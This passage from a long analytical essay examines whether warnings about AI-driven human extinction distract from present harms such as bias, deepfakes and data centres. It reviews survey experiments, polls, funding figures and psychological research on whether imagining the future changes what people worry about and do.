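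Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. They note that when Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and withdrew the feature for further testing. They also cite whistleblowers at OpenAI, who alleged that year that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, which suggests it wanted to suppress discussion of every kind of harm. Swoboda and colleagues also think that steering debate towards catastrophe would be risky for companies, since frightened voters may demand more regulation.

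These examples don't establish much. A company that has just embarrassed itself has to respond even if it would rather discuss something else, and a company that silences its staff may still want its chief executive to talk about the distant future. The claim that such framing is rare is also out of date since the September 2026 appeals for a slowdown. The point about strategy has held up better, because the executives' warnings did not quiet the opposition to data centres and gave people who disliked AI for other reasons one more argument.

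For politicians, the main example is Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These cases refute the claim that politicians stopped caring about present harms. But the limited-attention version of the argument concerns the time legislators spend on such bills, and they had already debated and passed this one when Newsom vetoed it. Two politicians from one party in one country are also a small sample, and President Trump revoked Biden's order the same month the preprint appeared.

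The reply to premise 2 is that attention and resources given to one problem are not always taken from another. Swoboda and colleagues cite data from Erich Grunewald suggesting that interest in existential risk may even increase interest in other risks. They concede that there could be some distraction. For example, removing bias and toxic language from training data may be a priority for someone concerned with current systems but useless to someone concerned with extinction.

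"Not always zero-sum" is enough to refute the view that any talk of extinction must distract, but not the view that it usually does. Similarly, premise 1 joins four effects together, so it is false if any one of them is missing, but a critic who believes only that executives dominate the debate does not need the other three. Premise 1 also leaves out the most common complaint, that people have limited attention. This enters only through premise 2, as an unstated reason why the effects would cause distraction.

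One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on existential risk and published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His position doesn't make the replies wrong, but readers who check whether executives gain from what they say have reason to do the same here, most obviously by looking at the choice of examples. Nearly all of the examples favour the authors' view, and the paper doesn't describe how they were selected. Swoboda and colleagues do show that the critics asserted a causal effect without demonstrating it, though the effect may still exist.

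### Does the dispute come down to probabilities?

People who think that AI is likely to kill everyone consider that danger more urgent than the problems it is said to distract from. Price and Connelly therefore criticise the *Nature* editorial for ignoring the consequences of being wrong, which they expect such an influential journal to consider.

Critics have sometimes answered that the people who issue warnings don't really believe them. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement thought that current systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should have shut down their data centres at once and handed everything over to governments. The Current Affairs headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* draws a similar conclusion without dismissing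 the danger. This is a strong moral demand but a poor test of belief, because someone can believe in the danger and still keep building on the theory that less careful people would otherwise get there first. Seymour attributes this reasoning to the companies' staff. It may be self-serving, but people do sincerely hold self-serving beliefs and act on them.

The probability of extinction matters a great deal in judging whether the lost attention would have done more good where it was. If the hypothetical committee gave up three hearings on present harms to study a 20% chance of extinction, many people would think it had chosen well. Far fewer would think so if the chance were 0.12%, the sceptical forecasters' estimate. The extinction hearings would crowd out the others in both cases, but they would be a distraction only if they did less good than the hearings they replaced.

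People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe could still disagree about how to divide attention between it and present harms. Gebru recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. His reason was the size of the loss, and someone who includes future generations in that loss will divide attention differently from someone who counts only people alive now.

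It also matters whether the attention helps. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon's warning did not answer the most essential question, what people should do about it. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% could agree. If a week of alarming television interviews does not reduce that risk, it distracts from both present harms and useful work to prevent extinction.

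The other versions of the argument depend much less on probabilities. Companies can profit from a real danger, as arms manufacturers do in a war, and that profit can still be harmful. If extinction is a serious possibility, everyone has a stake in the outcome, so it becomes more important that a few executives don't control the discussion. Critics needn't think the danger is imaginary. Marcetic, for example, says that people should worry about a future superintelligence, but he objects to a debate so fixed on it that they forget what flawed systems are already doing.

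His story about the Chinese ship involves both a present harm and a catastrophic risk. A chatbot caused the harm by being wrong, not by being clever, but a war between two nuclear powers could kill a large part of humanity. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues more generally that a flawed AI system in control of nuclear weapons is more likely to cause mass death than a superintelligent one, so work on present problems can reduce long-term risks. Brauner and Chan (2023), on the opposite side of the debate, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that concern about doomsday is no reason to stop talking about present harms.

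The two camps have little to disagree about when one safeguard serves both purposes, such as a rule that a person must check any AI-written intelligence before planes take off. But they compete for money and time when a measure helps with only one of the problems. For example, research on controlling a machine more capable than its makers will not help a defendant whom a bail algorithm has wrongly flagged this year, and auditing that algorithm for racial bias does almost nothing to control such a machine.

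## Is there evidence that attention to present harms has fallen?

The distraction argument holds only if more attention to extinction causes less attention to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues call this claim largely unsupported, but they rely on a handful of laws and Erich Grunewald's data from 2023. Better evidence has appeared since, at least about the general public.

### An experiment with headlines

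In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

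Participants then rated both kinds of danger. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause a given harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. On a ten-point scale in Study 3, the rise was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance.

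The same headlines had mixed effects on ratings of present harms. If they distracted people, the effects in this table should be negative.

| Question about present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
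| How likely are they? | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How big would the impact be? | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How big would the impact be? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would pass by luck alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

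Only the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2 suggests distraction. After adjustment, it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but relative to its scale it is as large as the 0.18-point rise in Study 1, so it was worth retesting. The retest in Study 3 found a small rise that could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published P values suggests that two studies of the same effect would differ this much only about once in a hundred times, so the difference may come from the design. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 were all American and rated every statement. Study 3 makes a large effect on Americans unlikely. By the same calculation, it would probably have detected a drop of more than about 0.2 points on any of its ten-point scales, but could have missed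 a smaller one.

Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though extinction would be worse than any amount of misinformation. The ten-point scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates the impact of misinformation an 8 can rate extinction at most two points higher.

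Rating scales also let participants raise every score at once, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose among issues. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank impacts, to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, to say whether they supported policies on AI. These answers would have come closer to measuring priorities and conduct, but the article's main text doesn't report them.

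Five headlines also can't show what months of alarming news would do. By 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of extinction warnings, so the experiments measured only the effect of a little more exposure. They also took place before the much louder warnings of September 2026, and the participants were members of an online survey panel, not journalists, legislators or funders. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release than in the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

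The Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* exposed its audience to much more discussion of extinction risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the share of respondents who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The survey didn't ask about bias, jobs or deepfakes, so it can't show whether the event distracted people from present harms.

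### Is worry limited?

The limited-attention version of the argument rests on what psychologists call the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have only so much emotional energy for worrying, so a new threat leaves less for the old ones. A rival theory, affect generalisation, holds that worry about one threat spreads to related threats. Early evidence favoured the finite pool hypothesis, since concern about climate change fell in Britain around the 2008 financial crisis.

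The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test, because few threats have dominated public life so completely. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned the climate fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

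Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted links that Americans shared on Facebook. The median daily share of links about climate change fell from 0.25% in the months before late March 2020 to 0.05% over the next four and a half months. The number of climate links also fell, so the smaller share was not just a result of more posts about the virus. Sharing briefly recovered that autumn, when record wildfires burned in the American West.

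So attention seems to be scarcer than worry. That is only partly reassuring, because a long loss of attention may reduce worry too. The University of Colorado Boulder reported experiments in which people who briefly focused on an environmental risk found it more frightening and more worth reducing. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, describes the evidence on worry as mixed and mentions findings that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts.

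Worries may also compete in one direction only. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (Marasco, Romano and Sotis, 2023) analysed surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019, using a type of model best known for describing predators and their prey. Rising concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, while rising concern about the environment often increased concern about the economy. Some of this competition comes from the survey question, which let people name at most two important issues, so adding a new worry could mean dropping an old one. If worries about AI behave similarly, fear of losing a job is more likely to crowd out fear of extinction than the other way round.

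The comparison with COVID-19 has limits. Biased software and a runaway superintelligence are both AI, so worry should spread between them more easily than between a virus and a warming climate. The rise in concern about present harms in Study 1 fits this, although the rise was weaker in Study 3. The pandemic also closed people's workplaces and killed their relatives. If it barely reduced worry about the climate, a week of frightening interviews about AI probably won't make many people stop worrying about deepfakes.

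### Grunewald's evidence from 2023

Talk of extinction might displace other things besides worry. In late 2023 Grunewald looked for signs of distraction in policy, web searches, social media, funding and the history of environmentalism. He works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the camp concerned with existential risk.

On policy, Grunewald pointed to Biden's executive order and to the bills that members of Congress introduced between June and November 2023 on subjects such as workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November supports Grunewald's argument less well, because three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with matters related to existential risk and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle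 the other harms.

Grunewald used a statistical model of web searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The clearest effects included fewer searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics" and more searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. Critics of the AI industry also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the extinction headlines of spring 2023.

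One explanation is that reporters covering the warnings wanted someone to dispute them. In that case, talk of extinction made the critics better known without necessarily making anyone more interested in the issues they campaign on. The model can't show whether this happened, because it assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing that drives both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is not accurate.

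Funding for work on present harms seems to have grown. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million, or about $443,000 a year. Ten American philanthropies then announced that they would spend more than $200 million on addressing present harms. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so they may have committed some of this money before the warnings.

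Grunewald recognised that the comparison with environmentalism proved little. Campaigners seldom complain that climate change distracts from overfishing or the loss of bird habitats, but this may be because most of them care about all of these problems. Grunewald concluded that the dispute about distraction mattered less than the dispute about how large the risks are.

### The public in 2026

Grunewald's data end before most of the events that critics now complain about. The warnings of September 2026 reached far more people, and pollsters asked about AI both before and after them. In August, a survey reported in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* found that the main fear was losing jobs to AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) again found concern about jobs in September, when most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October,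 the poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast found concern about jobs among supporters of both parties, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). These polls asked different questions, so they can't show a small decline, but there is no sign that people stopped worrying about losing jobs to AI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a better comparison, because the same pollster had asked about AI in March. At the end of September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The second figure had changed little since March, but it should have fallen if fear of extinction had displaced everyday worries. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using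 AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The first answer could cover both voice-cloning fraud and a terrorist's use of AI to make a new virus, so not everyone who chose it was necessarily thinking of present harms.

The 73% may also exaggerate how much people think about extinction, since the question suggested the answer. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of such risks, instead asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Without prompting, 34% of Americans mention AI, robots or computers.

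Liberals and conservatives also responded differently to the warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Both sides had heard the same scientists, so party politics probably explains part of the change, perhaps because a Republican president was on friendly terms with the industry.

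Extinction also seems to motivate people less than other concerns about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children moved them most and those about existential risk least. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. Of the AI harms that 3,467 British adults read about, extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. In February 2026, the campaign group PauseAI held its biggest protest yet in London, and about 300 people came.

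Even people who constantly talk about extinction haven't dropped other subjects. *From paperclips to bombs* analyses posts on LessWrong, an internet forum where superintelligence has long been a central concern. After the release of ChatGPT, discussion there moved towards more tangible risks, and most authors wrote about the full range of risks. However, the tangible risks discussed on LessWrong may not be the ones that concern Bender or Gebru, and a new product, rather than a warning about superintelligence, prompted the change.

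The most striking evidence comes from local votes on data centres. On November 3, 2026, weeks after the warnings, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counts 47 such votes by mid-November, including some from earlier in the year. In 46 of them, voters chose to limit development. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control among their concerns.

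These results refute the claim that a public frightened of extinction will stop acting on anything else, but they don't show that the warnings had no effect. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) had already listed 38 measures by September 21, and citizens' petitions had put 31 of them on the ballot. Collecting signatures takes weeks or months, so much of it must have happened before the warnings. The four measures that voters had decided by then all went the same way as the later ones. Opposition was already strong, and nobody knows whether it would have been stronger in November if Coxon had stayed silent.

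The warnings could even have increased the vote against data centres, since people who fear superintelligence have a reason to oppose the buildings that would house it. Data centres are also an unusually easy present harm to keep in mind, because residents can see the building and read the electricity bill, and the election gave them a date to act. A defendant wrongly flagged by a bail algorithm has no such visible signs of the harm and no set date to act on it.

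The evidence suggests that superintelligence scenarios have not greatly reduced the public's worry about present harms. The evidence is weaker on whether people spend less time on those harms.

### Journalists, legislators and funders

Crowding out is more plausible in the press, because a front page has a fixed size. The Facebook data from the pandemic suggest how quickly one subject can displace another, and Spisak and colleagues point out that editors may commission fewer stories about a subject once readers stop sharing them. Coverage of the data-centre votes shows that a present harm could still make national news two months after the warnings, but elections are always covered, and a wrongful arrest in the week of Coxon's resignation might not have been. Researchers could test for crowding out by counting the stories about wrongful arrests, deepfakes and benefit fraud algorithms in the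 weeks before and after the resignation, and comparing them with stories about something unrelated to AI. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to guess that coverage dipped for a few weeks, but speculative to claim a lasting decline.

Legislators have not abandoned present harms. In May 2025 the United States enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, later said publicly that it was wrong about both individual opinion and the coalitions that influence policy. He thought campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

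But laws are a crude measure of what governments pay attention to, because agendas can shift without any law changing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi do not rule this out.

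Britain provides the best example. After devoting most of its 2023 summit to the gravest risks, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That meant less attention to bias, which is a present harm. But the institute also took on crimes that AI already makes easier, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, so it shifted attention from some present harms to others. Extinction warnings may not have caused the shift either, since governments were by then keen to present AI as a matter of national security and growth. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, he removed both its provisions on bias and its reporting rules for the most powerful models, so attention to one kind of risk crowding out the other cannot explain that change.

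Critics often object to how funding is divided between work on superintelligence and work on present harms. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, complained in 2025 that perspectives centred on superintelligence and the far future attract "outsized resources". They may well, but they crowd out work on present harms only if the money would otherwise have gone there, and much of it comes from donors who became interested in AI because of existential risk. If those donors stopped believing in the danger, they might fund malaria nets instead. Foundations that already supported work on present harms seem to have increased their giving. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a programme meant to give ordinary people more influence over the technology.

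The risk is greater where one body, such as a research council, pays for both kinds of work out of a fixed budget.

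## Does thinking about the distant future make people act for it?

Even if superintelligence scenarios leave people as worried as ever about deepfakes, they could still do nothing for later generations. They make societies better stewards only if people who imagine a distant future come to care more about it and then give something up for it. Psychologists and economists have tested both steps, mostly with climate change or invented games and only recently with AI.

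### How bad people think extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. Most people would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought that losing the last survivors would be a greater loss than all the deaths before it, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent every later generation.

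In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 Britons a version of this question in which the near-extinction kills 80% of people. Of those who ranked the outcomes as Parfit expected, only 23% agreed with him about the last survivors, a view the researchers call judging extinction "uniquely bad". They gave some participants altered versions of the question. They also repeated the study with 855 Americans, and repeated two of the versions with 196 Oxford students.

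| Version | Britons who judged extinction uniquely bad | Americans | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| Nobody dies, but people can no longer have children | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| A short text mentions humanity's possible long future | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| A text promises a long and wonderful future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

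Every change raised the share by more than chance would readily explain, except the infertility scenario when shown to Americans. People seem to judge extinction mainly by the harm to its victims. When the victims were zebras, or nobody died, more participants thought about what humanity or zebras as a species would lose afterwards. Just mentioning the long future roughly doubled the share, so imagining that future can change what people think is at stake.

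The effect was largest when participants were told that later generations would live without war, crime or sadness. In MacAskill's terms, they had to assume that F, the value of the future if humanity survives, was close to 100%. Superintelligence scenarios more often describe how humanity loses its future than what that future would have been like.

None of this required participants to give anything up, or even to weigh extinction against other problems. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a separate sample of 185 Americans who judged extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Polls about extinction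 alone may therefore exaggerate how much people would give up to prevent it.

The median American in that second sample put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower this threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half of them first considered a risk to everyone in a city of one million people, which was meant to make the larger scale of extinction obvious. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. Yet the two groups gave almost the same answers about how to divide resources between preventing extinction and solving current problems, averaging 0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3.

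In a separate sample of 568 Americans, the researchers gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the arithmetic behind most versions of the attention claim. Most of those trained solved at least two of three practice problems. The training didn't change their priorities, but it lowered their estimates of the risk of extinction. Their median estimate was 5%, compared with 12% among untrained participants.

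These experiments measured concern about extinction in general, with AI as one of several possible causes, and took place before the warnings of 2026. Even so, they give reason to doubt that better arguments about the size of the loss will change what people want governments to do.

### Speaking for people who are not yet born

Economists in Japan have tried giving future people a representative instead. In "future design", an approach that Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed, some members of a group speak for an imaginary future generation. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, including Saijo, tested it on 180 students in *Negotiating with the future* (2016).

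The students played in groups of three, one group after another, and each group had ten minutes to choose between two options. Option A gave the first group 3,600 yen to share, but cut the next group's potential earnings by 900 yen. Option B gave the first group 2,700 yen and left the next group's choices as they were. Later groups faced the same choice with whatever earlier groups had left them. In one sequence all five groups chose A, and the last earned nothing from the game.

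In some sequences, one member of each group was told to negotiate for the groups that would follow, though this person still took a share of the present group's money. With such a representative, 60% of groups (21 of 35) chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% (7 of 25) without one. The representatives also seem to have persuaded others, since 54% of the ordinary members in their groups ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of members in groups without one. The effect was clearest in groups where at least one member had scored as selfish or competitive on a questionnaire.

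This experiment measured behavior, since choosing B cost each student about 300 yen. But it was small, and its 60 groups were not independent, because each could see what earlier groups in its sequence had chosen. Only the twelve sequences were independent. They averaged 3.0 sustainable choices out of five when groups had a representative and 1.4 when they did not. A rough test comparing whole sequences gives a P value of about 0.05, which is weaker evidence than the published 0.019.

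Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. The players could also see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room.

Later studies support the basic idea but suggest a limit. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, had people play 36 versions of the dilemma alone, and again found that players chose more sustainably when they took future generations' point of view. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two much larger experiments, with 1,393 and 1,781 people. Players were more likely to make a sacrifice for future members of their own group, and more selfish if outsiders would benefit. This was true both for groups the researchers had just invented and for Japan and China.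 A scenario about an American and a Chinese laboratory racing to build superintelligence might therefore lead readers to care about the future of only one country.

Japanese towns have used future design for real planning. Yahaba, in Iwate Prefecture, was the first municipality to adopt it, according to *Significance of emerging practices adopting “Imaginary Future Generations” (Ministry of the Future)*, an article from the Japanese economic policy institute RIETI. In 2015, residents met six times over half a year to draw up plans for 2060. Some groups spoke for the present, while others imagined travelling forward in time and living in the town at their current age. Researchers noticed that the groups speaking for the present tended to focus on the town's current state and unmet needs.

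The Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design* describes interviews six months later, in which the group speaking for the future said they had been "able to grasp the big picture" and to reconcile the interests of both generations. This is evidence about deliberation, though the participants were describing their own thinking to people who believed in the method. *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and Arai, 2025) reports on such a discussion with policymakers in one municipality.

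Researchers would have to follow the budgets of Yahaba and similar towns for years to show an effect on behavior. The representatives of future generations in these towns can only persuade, unlike the laws and public bodies that some countries have created for future generations.

### Legacies, letters and trees

People may also act for the future because they want to be remembered well. In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) recruited 312 Americans online and asked half of them to write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, while the others wrote nothing. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity.

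Essay writers offered to donate an average of $3.34 and the others $2.31, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The essay writers' intentions to behave in environmentally friendly ways rose by a similar amount, and their belief in climate change and their responsibility for it by a little less. The donation is a measure of behavior, but participants would give up money only if they won a lottery. The essay may also have worked for reasons unrelated to legacy. Thinking for six minutes about one's good influence on others could make anybody more generous, and there was only weak evidence that a stronger wish to leave a legacy explained the donations.

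*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar exercise in a far larger experiment, which compared eleven ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6%, more than any of the others.

Participants could then do up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and the researchers paid to plant a real tree for each page completed. None of the eleven exercises increased the number of trees planted, and the letter appeared to reduce it. This may be partly due to tiredness or lack of time, because the exercises that reduced planting were also the longest. After the researchers adjusted for time, five exercises increased planting, but the letter did not.

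This does not refute the legacy experiment, whose participants wrote an essay about themselves rather than a letter, and promised part of a bonus, which takes less effort than checking numbers. But it does show that the same exercise can raise support for a policy without improving people's conduct. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* found that people who gave more to future generations in an allocation task also supported climate policies more strongly, but the correlation alone does not show whether making people more generous would change their politics.

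### Fear with and without something to do

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of how people respond to images and symbols of climate change. Frightening ones attracted attention but were generally poor at getting people personally engaged, although campaigners often hope that a frightening picture of the future will move people when an argument has failed.

The experiment in 63 countries found a similar pattern. An exercise that provoked negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, the largest effect on any outcome, but it also appeared to reduce tree planting. Fear may therefore be better at getting people to share a message than at getting them to act on it. One would expect an extinction warning such as Jacob Coxon's to draw an enormous audience whether or not it led people to act.

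Fear does not always discourage people, though. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 exercises on 7,624 Americans. The exercise that most strengthened intentions to act asked people to imagine themselves living in a bad future that could result from failing to address climate change. It made them more afraid and angrier. Writing to a child they were close to came second, and made people angry, hopeful and determined.

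The frightening exercise presented the bad future as preventable. Participants then answered questions about twelve things they might do, including driving less, donating and contacting their representatives. A frightened person can try to reduce either the danger or the fear. If nothing will reduce the danger, it makes some sense to stop thinking about it.

Psychologists distinguish between believing that you can do something (self-efficacy) and believing that doing it will help (response efficacy). Telling people how much various actions would cut emissions increased response efficacy but didn't strengthen their intentions to take those actions. Imagining a preventable disaster strengthened intentions without increasing response efficacy. The two exercises that most increased self-efficacy, one of which was the letter, also strengthened intentions.

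So adding a list of remedies to a frightening story may not be enough. People seem to need some reason to see themselves as the ones who should act, such as anger, a child they know or confidence in their abilities. Even then, the effects were only on intentions, and the letter that strengthened intentions in America did not increase tree planting in the larger study.

The risk of extinction gives most people little reason to see themselves this way. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of Americans in one sample thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. Another sample rated who could make a meaningful difference on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave governments 5.8, companies 4.9 and ordinary citizens only 3.0. Respondents generally thought extinction could be prevented, but that preventing it was mostly up to others, which is roughly correct for most of them.

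### Experiments with AI scenarios

Recent studies show that people can quickly become more worried about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports that describing AI in human terms had almost no immediate effect on readers, but that texts explicitly about AI's risks changed their views within one session.

The audience at the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became more worried and more confident in their estimates of the risk. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among people who had known little about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is based on only 89 people who answered both surveys, and it has no comparison group. Some respondents may also have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted.

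Experts are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read articles and excerpts about AI safety. The experts generally liked the readings, but their concern rose so little that the change could be due to chance.

All three studies measured concern. The Social Change Lab trial in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* came a little closer to measuring behavior, because it asked about willingness to act. Extinction made people least willing to act. Job loss, the harm people mentioned first when unprompted, was also among the weakest motivators, so a familiar worry can evidently leave people as passive as a remote one.

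*From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests terror management theory as an explanation for the weak response to extinction. According to this theory, reminders of death make people so anxious that they defend themselves by minimising, avoiding or rejecting the information. This might explain why some readers put down a book about superintelligence, but it would not explain why the response to job loss was also weak. The lack of anything useful to do could explain both responses.

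Fear may also be unnecessary for political support. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report by the consultancy Engagious, found that people supported six AI policies, including giving citizens a say over data centres, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. If people already favour a policy for other reasons, a campaigner may gain little by frightening them and may lose part of the audience.

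### From the laboratory to superintelligence

The experiments that changed conduct differ from a typical superintelligence scenario in ways that make it risky to generalise from one to the other.

| | Future design game | Legacy experiment | Typical superintelligence scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person can do | Argue for the sustainable option and choose it | Give money to a charity | Little or nothing, unless the reader works in AI or government |
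| What it costs | About 300 yen | Up to $10 of a possible bonus | Unclear |
| Whether it helps future people | Certainly, by a known amount | Probably, by a small amount | Experts disagree |
| Mood | Neutral | Proud or hopeful | Frightening |
| Knowledge required | A minute or two of instructions | None | Some understanding of how AI systems work |

The exercise that provoked negative emotions is the closest comparison for a reader with no particular role. If AI resembles climate change in this respect, such a reader will probably be more worried, more willing to share the story and perhaps slightly more willing to support regulation, but no more likely to give up time or money. Nobody has measured this directly, because the AI studies did not record what people did afterwards.

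Future design applies best to groups with a real decision to make. In the earlier example of a machine that runs a national health service, the board could appoint one member to speak for the patients of 2060 when deciding whether to keep enough trained staff to run hospitals without the machine. This choice resembles the game because people today would pay to keep an option open for later generations.

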